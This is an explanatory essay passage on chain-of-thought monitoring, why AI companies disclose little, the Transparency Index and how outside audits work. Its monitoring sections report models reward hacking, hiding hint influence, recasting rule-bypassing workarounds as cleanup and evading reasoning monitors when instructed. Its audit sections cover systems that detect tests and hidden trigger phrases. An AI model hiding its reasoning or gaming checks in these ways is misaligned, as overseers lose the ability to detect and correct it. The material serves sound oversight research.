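The answer depended more on the text when the task was harder for the model. These three rows don't quite prove this, because Jia and Mu altered numbers in the maths problems but inserted false statements in the other tasks. They therefore also tried the missing combinations and found that difficulty mattered far more than the kind of error. False statements led to a wrong answer in only 6.5% of the school maths cases, while altered numbers did so in 64.5% of cases on a harder arithmetic task.

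The same pattern appeared in a small Llama model. A small model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 showed a weaker pattern, carrying fewer errors through to its answers. Jia and Mu attribute this to training that encouraged the model to check its own work. They did not test large commercial models.

When a model's written reasoning has been tampered with, a correct answer is harder to interpret than a wrong one. The model may have ignored the error, or it may have noticed and corrected it, which shows that it read the reasoning. Jia and Mu asked an AI judge to separate open corrections from cases where the model silently ignored the error. The proportion of correct answers classed as silent ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the judge's instructions, and only the proportion of wrong answers was stable.

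This experiment doesn't contradict the hint experiments. It tests whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, while they test whether the reasoning reveals what influenced it. A professor's opinion might lead a model to write a bad argument for C that never mentions the professor, and the model might then depend heavily on that argument when it answers.

### Useful without being complete

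An applicant needs the actual reason for a refusal, but someone monitoring an AI system for misconduct only needs its reasoning to show signs of misconduct often enough. This is the main reply to the hint experiments, and OpenAI made it early, in a March 2025 paper. *CoT Monitoring* accepted that a chain of thought might leave out significant parts of a model's reasoning. It tested whether a second language model, GPT-4o, could detect reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) during training on coding tasks. GPT-4o did much better when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions and outputs.

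The reply is most convincing when the misconduct requires reasoning that the model can't do without writing. A model may be able to pick a biased answer in a single pass, but a plan that takes thousands of words to work out has to be written down. Jia and Mu's results fit this, since the models relied on the text most when the task was hard for them. But Jia and Mu caution that on hard tasks an error in the text may affect the answer before a monitor can intervene.

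The range of tasks that force a model to reason in writing seems to be shrinking quickly as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September, reports a test by the UK's AI Security Institute of how well the model solves maths problems without writing any reasoning. The model got half the problems right at a difficulty that would take a person 30.9 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warns that the new figure may be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training.

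OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less useful to a monitor than its predecessor's, mostly because it was shorter and often left out evidence the monitor needed. The wording was sometimes a problem too. In coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning described a workaround as bypassing the rules, while GPT-6 Astra's tended to describe it as ordinary code cleanup. OpenAI does not regard this as proof of deliberate concealment.

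One result conflicts with Young's. On a set of health questions that tested the influence of a patient's opinion, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning tended to give what looked like an independent argument, but its final answers cited the patient's influence more often than the earlier model's had. Reading only the reasoning can therefore also miss such an influence, so a monitor should have both the reasoning and the final answer.

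### Control over the text

Monitoring also depends on the model being unable to shape its reasoning for whoever reads it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported reassuring results. Researchers gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks, each combining an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, the research paper on these tests, gives the example of a genetics problem in which the model must not write "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions of this kind only 5% of the time.

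Two trends also looked encouraging. Models had less control when they reasoned for longer, and one small model's control fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a program scores a model's attempts and adjusts the weights to favour the high-scoring ones. But OpenAI did not know why control was so low and said it might not stay low.

Within six months, OpenAI's models became much better at following instructions about their chains of thought. OpenAI compared three models on chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, because short texts are easier to control. GPT-5.5 complied with 1.7% of the instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol with 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra with 60.9%. In one published example, GPT-6 Astra was told to think about anything except the question, which asked who was known as the "masked man on the white horse". Its reasoning described sunlight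 on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, but it still answered correctly.

Obeying a formatting instruction is only a proxy for hiding misconduct. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) found that models that were better at keeping content out of their reasoning were sometimes harder to monitor, but models that were better at adding words or changing the style were mostly easier to monitor. The overall figure of 60.9% is therefore hard to interpret by itself. Models hiding misconduct is still a concern, because GPT-6 Astra improved on all eight types of instruction, including the one about avoiding words.

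GPT-6 Astra sometimes escaped the monitors when OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, but it could not hide reasoning that a task required. In a report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says that its November model, GPT-6.2 Astra, evades monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

### Training that reaches the reasoning

Developers can make a chain of thought less informative by grading it during training. Suppose a model cheats on 20 of 100 coding tasks, and its reasoning mentions the cheating every time. If a grader reads the reasoning and gives those 20 attempts low scores, training can raise the scores by removing either the cheating or the mentions of it. If it removes 18 of the mentions and none of the cheating, a monitor that relies on the text will detect cheating on 2% of tasks instead of 20%.

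Partly for this reason, OpenAI has committed to not training the reasoning text directly, but companies have done so by accident. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines one case that OpenAI disclosed. In some of the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent models, the language models that graded attempts had access to the reasoning. OpenAI discovered this after it built a system to detect such exposure automatically and ran it on past training. It also presented evidence that the exposure had not damaged monitoring, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

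Anthropic made a similar mistake. A technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward calculation during the training of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and it went unnoticed for a long time. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an earlier error that affected fewer episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process at that point. Outsiders could not have discovered any of these errors from the models' answers. They know about them only because the companies looked and reported what they found.

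Keeping graders away from a model's reasoning may not be enough to keep that reasoning trustworthy. Young recounts that when Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make models exploit hints more often, the models mentioned the hints in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, the opposite of the trend in the March results, although OpenAI is "fairly confident" that the reasoning was not directly graded to any significant extent. The model's ability to solve problems without writing anything grew at the same time, but OpenAI has not established what caused the increase in control.

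OpenAI is now investigating whether it can reverse the change in future models, and is looking into monitors that use activations instead of text. It also says that it will not accept a further loss of monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The system card does not give that limit.

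## Why platforms disclose so little

Companies know much more about their models than they publish. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), a yearly Stanford University survey found that developers most often released notable models in 2025 through an API, a connection over which customers send inputs and receive outputs. Developers rarely shared their training code.

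Platforms have several reasons to withhold information. Some justify withholding it from the public but not from an auditor who has agreed to keep it confidential.

### Copying by rivals

An explanation can reveal part of the model it explains. For the bank with the four-line points card, the gradient (how much the score changes as each input changes) is the list of points. If the bank explained a refusal by sending the applicant the gradient, a rival lender could copy the whole card from that one letter. A rival who saw only final scores would need at least four different applications to work out the same four numbers.

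*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) proves a similar result for small networks. A network with d inputs and one middle layer of h units has roughly d × h weights. Each output is a single number, so someone who sees only outputs needs on the order of d × h queries to recover the network. A gradient contains d numbers, and on the order of h log h gradient queries are enough, however many inputs there are. For 1,000 inputs and 100 units, that is about 460 queries instead of 100,000, ignoring constant factors. The proof assumes that no unit's weights are a combination of the other units' weights, and it doesn't cover deeper networks.

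Milli and colleagues trained copies of deeper networks and counted the queries needed. A copy of one network that read handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, but needed 1,000 output queries to do the same. For two larger image networks, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. Smoothing the gradients, as some explanation methods do, gave practically no protection against copying.

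Other kinds of explanation carry different risks. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one, about 1,000 queries that returned counterfactual explanations produced a copy of the model that agreed with the original on roughly 93% of a standard set of records. In another, LIME and SHAP scores for single pixels were little use for copying image models. Oksuz and colleagues also point out that attackers can sometimes calculate explanations from a model's ordinary outputs, so refusing to explain anything does not fully protect a platform.

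This evidence supports limiting the number and precision of explanations a stranger can request. It is a weaker argument against giving an applicant a single counterfactual explanation. The simplest models are the exception, because a single gradient can reveal an entire points card. A lender that follows Rudin's advice and publishes a readable model also reveals it to competitors.

### Why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning

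In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The company decided to show users a model-written summary instead of this text. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) lists the considerations behind the decision as user experience, competitive advantage and the option to monitor the chain of thought.

The announcement explains only the last of these in any detail. OpenAI wanted to be able to search the model's reasoning for warning signs, such as an attempt to manipulate the user. This works only if the model can write freely, so OpenAI could not train the reasoning to follow its content policies or to please users. Without that training, the reasoning may contain objectionable material, which OpenAI did not want users to see.

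The first part of this argument is sound, since grading a chain of thought can remove the signs of misconduct without removing the misconduct. But that is a reason not to train the text, and a company could follow that rule and still display the text with a warning. OpenAI might reply that complaints about visible reasoning would create pressure to clean it up. That reply has some force for a product with millions of users, but it doesn't apply to an auditor, who would read the text for the same reason OpenAI does.

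OpenAI did not say what it meant by competitive advantage. Simon Willison, a software developer, took it to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop other companies from training their models on the reasoning, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024), written on the day of the release. In this kind of copying, called distillation, a rival sends questions to a strong model and trains its own model to reproduce the responses. For a hard maths problem, the final answer might be a single number, while the chain of thought contains pages of working to learn from.

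*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, an essay on the dispute over hidden reasoning, says that OpenAI later accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models to build R1, a rival reasoning model. If the accusation is correct, hiding the raw text may have made distillation harder but did not prevent it.

Willison called the decision a big step backwards, objecting that developers who build products on a model need to know how it handled a complicated request. Developers also had to pay for the text they could not see. According to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, API users did not receive the summary at first. The essay adds that outsiders have no tools to check whether a summary matches the full text. The chain of thought may omit things that influenced the answer, and a summary can omit more.

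OpenAI acknowledged that its decision had disadvantages and said it would partly make up for them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from its reasoning in its answer. This may work for a clever step in a proof, but it seems less likely to work for an influence that would make the answer look bad. In Young's experiments with planted hints, a later OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B, usually mentioned the hint in its reasoning but never in its answers.

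DeepSeek, by contrast, showed R1's full reasoning to everyone. Users liked this, and it put pressure on Western companies to do the same. In 2025, *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* listed Anthropic as also showing the full text, while OpenAI still showed a summary. Companies can change such policies with any new model.

A company can hide a model's reasoning only if it keeps the weights private, because anyone who runs a model on their own machine can read everything it writes. In September 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* reported that the four highest-scoring models on one widely used index were closed and the next four had open weights. So a customer who wants to be sure of seeing the reasoning must accept a slightly weaker model.

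### Gaming a known rule

Milli and colleagues mention another legitimate reason for secrecy, which is that people can game a rule once they know it. If a bank announces that it checks every transfer of $1,000 or more for fraud, thieves will send $999, and the checks will mostly delay honest customers.

Lending rules are often different. An applicant who learns that debt counts against them may pay off some of it, which makes them a safer borrower. But if they learn that the three-unit loan network would have approved them with six months in the job instead of two years, they may be tempted to lie about when they started. The bank can prevent this by checking the start date with the employer. It should also ask why its model penalises a steady job, and secrecy makes it less likely that anyone will.

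The risk of gaming is a good reason for a platform to stay silent about an input that people can easily fake and the platform can't easily check. AI developers face a version of this problem with training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a yearly assessment of how much AI companies disclose, records that Google gave data poisoning as a reason for withholding details of its data. Someone who knows which websites a company collects text from could plant harmful material there.

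### Personal data in explanations

Suppose a clinic trains a model only on patients with a particular illness. Anyone who can work out that a neighbour's record was in the training data learns the neighbour's diagnosis. Trying to work this out is called membership inference. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019), the first extensive study of how releasing explanations can leak training data, found that gradient-based explanations were a major source of such leaks. A model often behaves differently on records it was trained on, and gradients can expose the difference.

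The risk varies a great deal. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack that used the distance between a person's record and the nearest counterfactual to guess whether that person was in the training data. On one set of loan data, it correctly flagged 5.13% of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging 1% of outsiders. With 1,000 people in each group, it would flag about 51 members and 10 outsiders. Most members would not be flagged, but an attacker could be fairly confident that anyone flagged was a member. On several other combinations of data and method, the attack did little better than guessing.

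Explanations can also reveal private information about the person they describe. For a points card, the SHAP score for income is the number of points per $10,000 multiplied by the difference between the applicant's income and the reference income. If the card gives 10 points per $10,000, the reference is $60,000 and the letter shows −20 for income, a thief who steals the letter and knows the card can calculate that the applicant earns $40,000. Oksuz and colleagues report that an attacker can recover inputs exactly when the model is linear and the scores are exact. Researchers have also demonstrated approximate versions of the attack on commercial services from Google, Microsoft and IBM.

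In a study of 15 explanation methods, countermeasures reduced membership leaks by 46.5% to 95% while making the explanations at most 3.3% less useful on average. Oksuz and colleagues warn that no defence works in every case. Still, these results are mainly a reason to choose an explanation's form carefully and store it securely, and they don't justify refusing to explain a decision to the person it concerns.

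### Written evidence of a flaw

Suppose a platform's engineers discover that its lending model lowers some applicants' scores for staying longer in a job. A written report would help them fix the fault. It would also help rejected applicants show that the company knew about the fault, though the company might be able to keep the report out of court as a trade secret. The company may therefore be safest if it doesn't publish the report, or doesn't investigate at all.

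Companies' disclosures fit this account. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies they assessed published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. They suggest that good capability results help sell a model, while disclosing its risks may invite lawsuits. All 13 companies published their terms of use, which can help a company defend itself in court.

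Training data is particularly sensitive because copyright holders have sued several developers. Anthropic settled one of these cases for $1.5 billion. A detailed list of sources could show other copyright holders that they have a claim.

Fear of legal exposure is hard to separate from fear of copying, but models with open weights help distinguish the two. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The developers had already let everyone copy the finished models, so they can't have withheld the data to protect the weights. They may consider their choice and preparation of data a commercial secret, but legal exposure is at least as plausible an explanation.

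### The cost of explaining

A shortage of staff can't be the main reason Google discloses so little. Google scored 41 out of 100 on the Transparency Index, while Writer, a start-up that sells AI to businesses, scored 72. Preparing a report does take considerable work, since companies had four weeks to answer 100 questions and could ask for two more weeks. One company that declined to take part said its team was too busy to prepare one.

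A company can more reasonably cite cost when it doesn't have the information itself. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that studying one attribution graph takes one to two hours. At that rate, a platform that handled a million requests a day would need at least 125,000 trained people working eight hours a day to study one graph per request. A program can produce a counterfactual with far less work, and a company that has already tested its model for bias only has to publish the results. Cost is therefore a reason not to give a full account of every decision, but it doesn't excuse giving no explanation at all.

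### When silence gives a seller away

If customers treated silence as a bad sign, companies with good models would want to disclose, and only those with something to hide would stay quiet. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out this idea in separate 1981 papers.

Suppose three sellers offer products of quality 90, 50 and 10. Each seller knows the quality of its own product, but buyers know only the three values, not which seller has which. Buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth, so if no seller discloses anything, they pay the average of 50 for each.

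If proof is free, the seller whose product is worth 90 proves it and receives 90 instead of 50. Buyers now know that the other two products are worth 50 and 10, so they offer the average, 30, for each. The seller whose product is worth 50 then does better by proving its quality too. Buyers can now tell that the last product is worth 10, even though its seller has stayed silent. Economists call this process unravelling.

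| Quality | Seller's gain if proof is free | If proof costs 25 | If proof is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 (proves it) | 65 (proves it) | 50 |
| 50 | 50 (proves it) | 30 (stays silent) | 50 |
| 10 | 10 (stays silent) | 30 (stays silent) | 50 |

If proof costs 25, the best seller still pays for it, because it keeps 90 − 25 = 65, more than the 50 it would receive if it stayed silent too. The middle seller would keep only 25 after paying for proof, so it stays silent and receives 30. The worst seller also receives 30, which is 20 more than its product is worth. Buyers can no longer tell whether a silent seller is the middle one or the worst.

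The outcome also depends on what buyers expect. If they assumed that every product sold without proof was worth 10, the middle seller would pay for proof, since keeping 25 is better than receiving 10. Buyers who insist on evidence can therefore sustain more disclosure than buyers who accept its absence.

Unravelling never begins when quality can't be verified. All three sellers can claim a quality of 90, but buyers have no reason to believe any of them, so each product sells for 50. The same problem arises when a platform says its unreadable network never discriminates and nobody can test the claim. A platform with a fair model gains nothing by saying so, because a platform with an unfair one can say the same.

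The theory also assumes that sellers know the quality of their products. Developers of deep networks often don't, because they can't fully interpret the networks they train. A customer who hears nothing about a model's flaws can't tell whether the company is concealing them or has never found them.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best measure of what companies disclose is the Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues asked 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's flagship model. Thirty-four questions are about the data, computing power and other resources that went into the model, 30 are about the model itself, and 36 are about how people use it and what the company does about misuse. A company gets one point for each question on which it has disclosed enough.

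The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then correct or add to their answers, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

| Main customers | Scores out of 100 | Average |
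|---|---|---|
| Businesses | IBM 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, Amazon 39 | 68 |
| Businesses and consumers | Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, Mistral 18, xAI 14 | 30 |
| Consumers | Meta 31, Midjourney 14 | 23 |

The average score for all 13 companies was 40, down from 58 in 2024. The fall looks worse than it was because the researchers changed the questions and the set of companies. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, 55 were new, and several others became stricter. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which all scored poorly, entered the Index for the first time. The scores of the nine companies that took part in both years fell by five or six points on average. Among these, IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37.

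Individual answers are clearer evidence of a decline. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named none in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) states that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to take part by writing a report, down from 74% the year before. In October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated the 2025 edition as the latest, so there is no comparable measure of the models released since.

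In their replies, the companies often cite competition. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions by saying the information was proprietary and that it was protecting competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google argued that exact figures for computing power, combined with a description of the model and its data, would help rivals work out its methods. Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about computing power for the models that outsiders believe used the most.

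Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) concludes that scores mainly reflect how much priority each company gives to transparency, not industry-wide pressures. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. IBM was the only company to give outside parties such as auditors access to its training data. But it put the total cost of its model at $10 million, which is small for this industry. A company that has spent far more to build one of the world's strongest models has more to lose from imitation, so IBM's example doesn't prove Google's fears groundless.

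Companies that sell to businesses scored higher, which fits the theory of disclosure. A bank that builds a service on another company's model takes on some of its risks, so the bank has a reason to ask about training data and safety tests before signing a contract, while most people who use a chatbot or an image generator don't ask. All four business-focused companies wrote their own reports, which tends to raise a score, but this doesn't explain the whole difference, because the other three companies that did so, Google, Meta and OpenAI, averaged only 36. The pattern is only suggestive, since the group has just four companies and Amazon scored 39. One company even declined to take part because it thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a business that serves other businesses.

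Open weights did not guarantee a high score either. IBM and AI21 Labs release their weights and scored well, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba also release theirs and averaged 30. A customer can run these three companies' models and still know little about what went into them.

A high score doesn't show that a model is good, or even that a company's statements are true. Outsiders can check some answers, such as whether the weights are available, but can't easily check others, such as how much computing power a company used.

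### What a platform could tell an auditor

Most of these reasons apply less strongly to an auditor than to the public. An auditor isn't a rival lender, a fraudster or an identity thief, and can sign an agreement not to pass on what the platform reveals.

| Reason for silence | Towards the public | Towards a confidential auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Good for weights, raw gradients and detailed training methods | Weak if the auditor works on the platform's own machines |
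| Gaming | Good where people can easily fake an input | Very weak |
| Personal data | Good for other people's records and explanations | Weak if the auditor protects the data |
| Legal exposure | Explains silence but doesn't justify it | The same |
| Cost | Good only for information the company doesn't have | Similar, though one audit can serve many customers |

Copying remains a concern, because auditors can be careless or later work for a competitor. A platform can reduce this risk by letting auditors run tests on its machines without giving them a copy of the weights. A training method would be harder to protect, because an auditor can remember it. But an auditor doesn't need to know how the company kept training costs low to test whether a lending model discriminates.

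A confidential audit can still leave a company exposed to legal risk. The company might refuse one for fear that a court will order the auditor to hand over any notes about a flaw, but the people harmed by the flaw have a strong interest in its discovery. A government could encourage audits by limiting how others may use the findings in court, though the people harmed might then lose evidence they need.

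*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* proposes several levels of access to reasoning text. Businesses that use a model for critical work would see the full text, safety researchers would see enough to test their methods, and regulators could audit how high-risk systems reach decisions. This would answer much of Willison's complaint without showing everything to the public. It wouldn't fully satisfy OpenAI, because a business customer could use the full text to train a competing model.

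Tran argues that secrecy has become a commercial and political asset, and that oversight is therefore moving from demands for explanation towards audits and certificates. Tran compares this to the regulation of medicines, which regulators have approved on trial evidence without knowing exactly how they worked. The comparison is helpful, but a platform can replace its model overnight, whereas a medicine's formula stays the same after approval.

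A trusted auditor could also change which of the three sellers disclose their quality. If an audit cut the cost of proof from 25 to 15, the middle seller would keep 35 by proving its quality, more than the 30 it receives for staying silent. It would then agree to the audit, and buyers would know that the only silent seller had a quality of 10.

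## What an outside audit can establish

An auditor who has only query access to a lending platform can send it applications and count the mistakes. Suppose an auditor sends 3,000, checks every decision against the lender's stated policy and finds no failures. The true failure rate, p, may still be above zero. The chance that 3,000 independent queries all come out right is (1 − p)^3000, so the auditor can work out how high p could be before a clean run became a 5% fluke:

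(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%

An auditor who runs 3,000 queries without finding a failure can say with 95% confidence that the system fails in no more than about one decision in 1,000. If the platform makes ten million decisions a year, that rate still allows 10,000 failures. For any long run without a failure, dividing 3 by the number of queries gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate at the same confidence. To show that the platform makes no more than 100 failures a year, the auditor would need about 300,000 queries without a failure.

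### Comparing two groups

An audit for discrimination has to compare rates. Suppose a lender approves 20% of applicants from one group and 16% from another. A small sample would show some gap even if the lender treated both groups alike, so the auditor needs enough cases to tell a real difference from chance:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.20 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.84] / (0.20 − 0.16)² ≈ 1,440

Here n is the number of applications from each group. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size (80% power). The term in square brackets measures the random variation in the two groups' decisions. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a gap half as wide takes about four times as many applications.

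| Approval rates | Applications needed from each group |
|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | About 200 |
| 20% and 16% | About 1,440 |
| 20% and 18% | About 6,000 |

With only 500 applications from each group, the auditor would miss the four-point gap about 62% of the time. Whether that helps the lender depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a hypothesis test and compare the test's starting assumption to a legal presumption. If the law presumes that the lender is fair, a small sample protects it, because the auditor will probably fail to prove the gap. If the lender has to prove that any gap is below four points, 500 applications per group are too few, because even if both groups came out at exactly 18%, the margin of error on the difference would be 4.8 points either way. With 1,440 applications from each group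 and the same rates, the margin would be 2.8 points, and the lender could prove that the gap is below four.

With query access, an auditor can also run a smaller test, sending each application twice and changing only the applicant's stated sex. If that change flips the decision in 4% of pairs, testing 75 pairs gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one flip. But this test detects only the effect of the stated sex itself. A model might not use stated sex but still penalise gaps in employment, which are more common among women, and the two decisions in every pair would be the same.

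### What the figures take for granted

The 0.1% limit holds only if the queries are independent and resemble the applications that real people send. If the auditor produces 3,000 queries by rewording each of 30 applications 100 times, the auditor may learn little more than from 30 queries, and the limit from 30 queries without a failure is about 10%. The 0.1% limit also assumes that the checker recognises every failure. If the checker misses half of them, the limit doubles to 0.2%.

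A low overall failure rate can hide a high rate in a small group. If recent immigrants make up 5% of applicants, a random sample of 3,000 includes about 150 of them. If the auditor finds no failures among those 150, the auditor can conclude only that the failure rate for recent immigrants is below about 2%. In a year of ten million decisions, all 10,000 possible failures could be among the 500,000 recent immigrants who applied. An auditor who suspects this can sample more people from that group.

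Rare triggers are harder to detect because the auditor doesn't know where to look. Suppose a model approves any application containing a certain odd phrase, which turns up by accident in one application in a million. A sample of 3,000 random queries has only a 0.3% chance of including it, and the auditor would need about three million queries for a 95% chance. The 0.1% limit is still correct as long as the phrase appears only by accident. But once a fraudster discovers the phrase and sells it to others, real applications stop resembling the sample and the limit no longer applies.

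Updates cause a similar problem, since the result applies only to the version that the auditor tested. If the platform replaces its model halfway through the audit, the auditor has 1,500 clean queries on each version and a limit of 0.2% for each. Applying the result to a model introduced after the audit, even a day later, means assuming without evidence that it resembles the old one.

A clean result can also mean that the auditor didn't try hard enough. OpenAI warns in guidance on outside evaluations that a standard test set-up can understate what a model can do if it leaves out software that would help the model with the task.

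### What deeper access adds

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors often need more access than querying a model gives them. They compare several kinds of access, including partial access, which they call grey-box, and "outside-the-box" access to documents and data about the model.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can look for |
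|---|---|---|
| Query | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Failures on test cases, gaps between groups |
| Partial | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible output | Failures that are possible but rarely appear, and cases that come close to failing |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to train the model further | Inputs that a program has designed to cause failures, dormant abilities, internal causes |
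| Outside the model | Source code, training data, documents, the company's own test results | Faults in the data or method, weak safeguards, better targets for testing |

Even a small amount of internal information can save an auditor many queries. Say a medical chatbot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of answering "yes" to a question about mixing two drugs when the only safe answer is "no". An auditor who sees only answers would need to ask about 3,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. If the platform reveals the probability of each possible next word, the auditor can see the 0.1% probability of "yes" with a single query.

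With white-box access, a program can use gradients to search for failures. It starts from an ordinary input, calculates which small change would push the model furthest towards a bad output, makes that change and repeats. An auditor is more likely to find something like the odd phrase this way than by waiting for it to turn up. Casper and colleagues add that a model that withstands such attacks deserves more confidence than one that has withstood only queries.

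An auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether a dangerous ability comes back. Safety training may have taught the model to refuse certain requests without removing the knowledge needed to fulfil them, so a refusal is weak evidence that the ability is gone. Someone who stole the weights could restore the ability with the same kind of training.

An auditor who can only send queries also cannot study the parts of a system separately. A platform may place a filter between its model and its customers, and if the filter blocks nearly every bad answer, the system will do well in a test. An auditor who can test the model without the filter will learn how much that result depends on the filter.

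Auditors can learn things from the company's documents and data that they can't learn from the model's weights. If a lending model lowers the score of people who stay longer in a job, the training records might show that the lender's past customers with long careers were mostly close to retirement. The records can also show whether the auditor's test questions were in the training data, in which case the model may have memorized the answers. Auditors can also use the company's own test results to find known weak spots.

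The tools for reading a model's activations can miss a problem, so an audit that uses them may not find it. But Barez and colleagues count deception among the failures that behavioural tests do not reliably catch, and to look for such failures an auditor has little choice but to examine the model's internals.

### The case for starting with queries

Cen and Alur agree that queries can be insufficient, but they regard query access as the minimum that every auditor should get. The main advantage they see is that query results are clearly evidence about the system's behaviour. If a lender's training data contain biased decisions, the finished model may or may not have learned the bias. But if the model rejects an applicant and accepts an otherwise identical one of the other sex, the problem is in the model's decisions and not only in the data.

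Queries also cost less than a study of the weights and reveal less of the platform's technology, so an auditor can repeat them often. The same test applications work on a points card, a decision tree and a deep network, and the auditor doesn't have to redesign them when the platform changes its training method. An auditor can query a system before it goes into use, or test it on situations that haven't occurred yet, such as a recession in which half the applicants have just lost their jobs.

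Cen and Alur also accept that queries can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. They suggest adding partial access where the question requires it, but think auditors often don't need to see the whole training process, because an audit tailored to every detail of one system would be hard to repeat on others.

The two papers therefore disagree less than it might seem, and the right level of access depends on the claim. A few thousand well-chosen queries can show whether a lender approves men and women at similar rates better than inspecting the weights can. But no practical number of queries is enough to establish that a model has no hidden behaviour that a rare input could trigger. Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors always state what access they had, since "no problems found" means something different at each level.

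Companies have an interest in this choice. Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" of checking a system than direct access to its source code, according to Casper and colleagues, who call the claim unsubstantiated.

### Safeguards against special treatment

A system or its owner may behave differently when either detects a test. An auditor can make tests harder to detect in several ways.

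An auditor can send unannounced queries from ordinary customer accounts, spreading them over weeks and using realistic details so that the platform can't easily pick them out. This works well for a chatbot that anyone can use. It is harder with a lender, because lenders check identities and a made-up applicant has no credit history. The lender can solve this by mixing the auditor's cases with its real ones, as long as the platform doesn't know which they are.

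If a bank keeps every input it sends to the platform and every score it gets back, the auditor can also resend a random sample of those inputs and check whether the scores match. If the platform handles 2% of real applications differently from test cases, a sample of 150 records gives a 95% chance of catching at least one difference. A mismatch might have an innocent cause, such as an update or a model that includes some randomness, so the auditor has to ask about it before drawing conclusions. A perfect match makes it more likely that the auditor tested the model customers get, but proving it requires other methods. The records also show the auditor what real applications look like.

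The third safeguard is for the auditor to choose the cases. A platform that chooses them can leave out the ones it handles badly. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test in advance can change the model's outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. The auditor should therefore keep the cases secret, use new ones each time and write down the selection method before seeing any results. Writing down the method first also makes it harder for the auditor to drop an awkward case or keep searching until something looks bad.

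### Who lets the auditor in

Most of these safeguards require someone's permission. A platform's terms of use may forbid false accounts or large numbers of automated queries, and the company can close the account of an auditor who ignores them. In the United States, researchers also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. The Supreme Court narrowed the law's scope in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*, but NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, reports that the ruling has not fully removed researchers' fears.

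A bank that rents a model can write audit rights into its contract, including the right to keep records, run tests and learn of updates in advance. A large bank can probably get these terms, but a small employer using the same platform may have to accept whatever terms it is offered.

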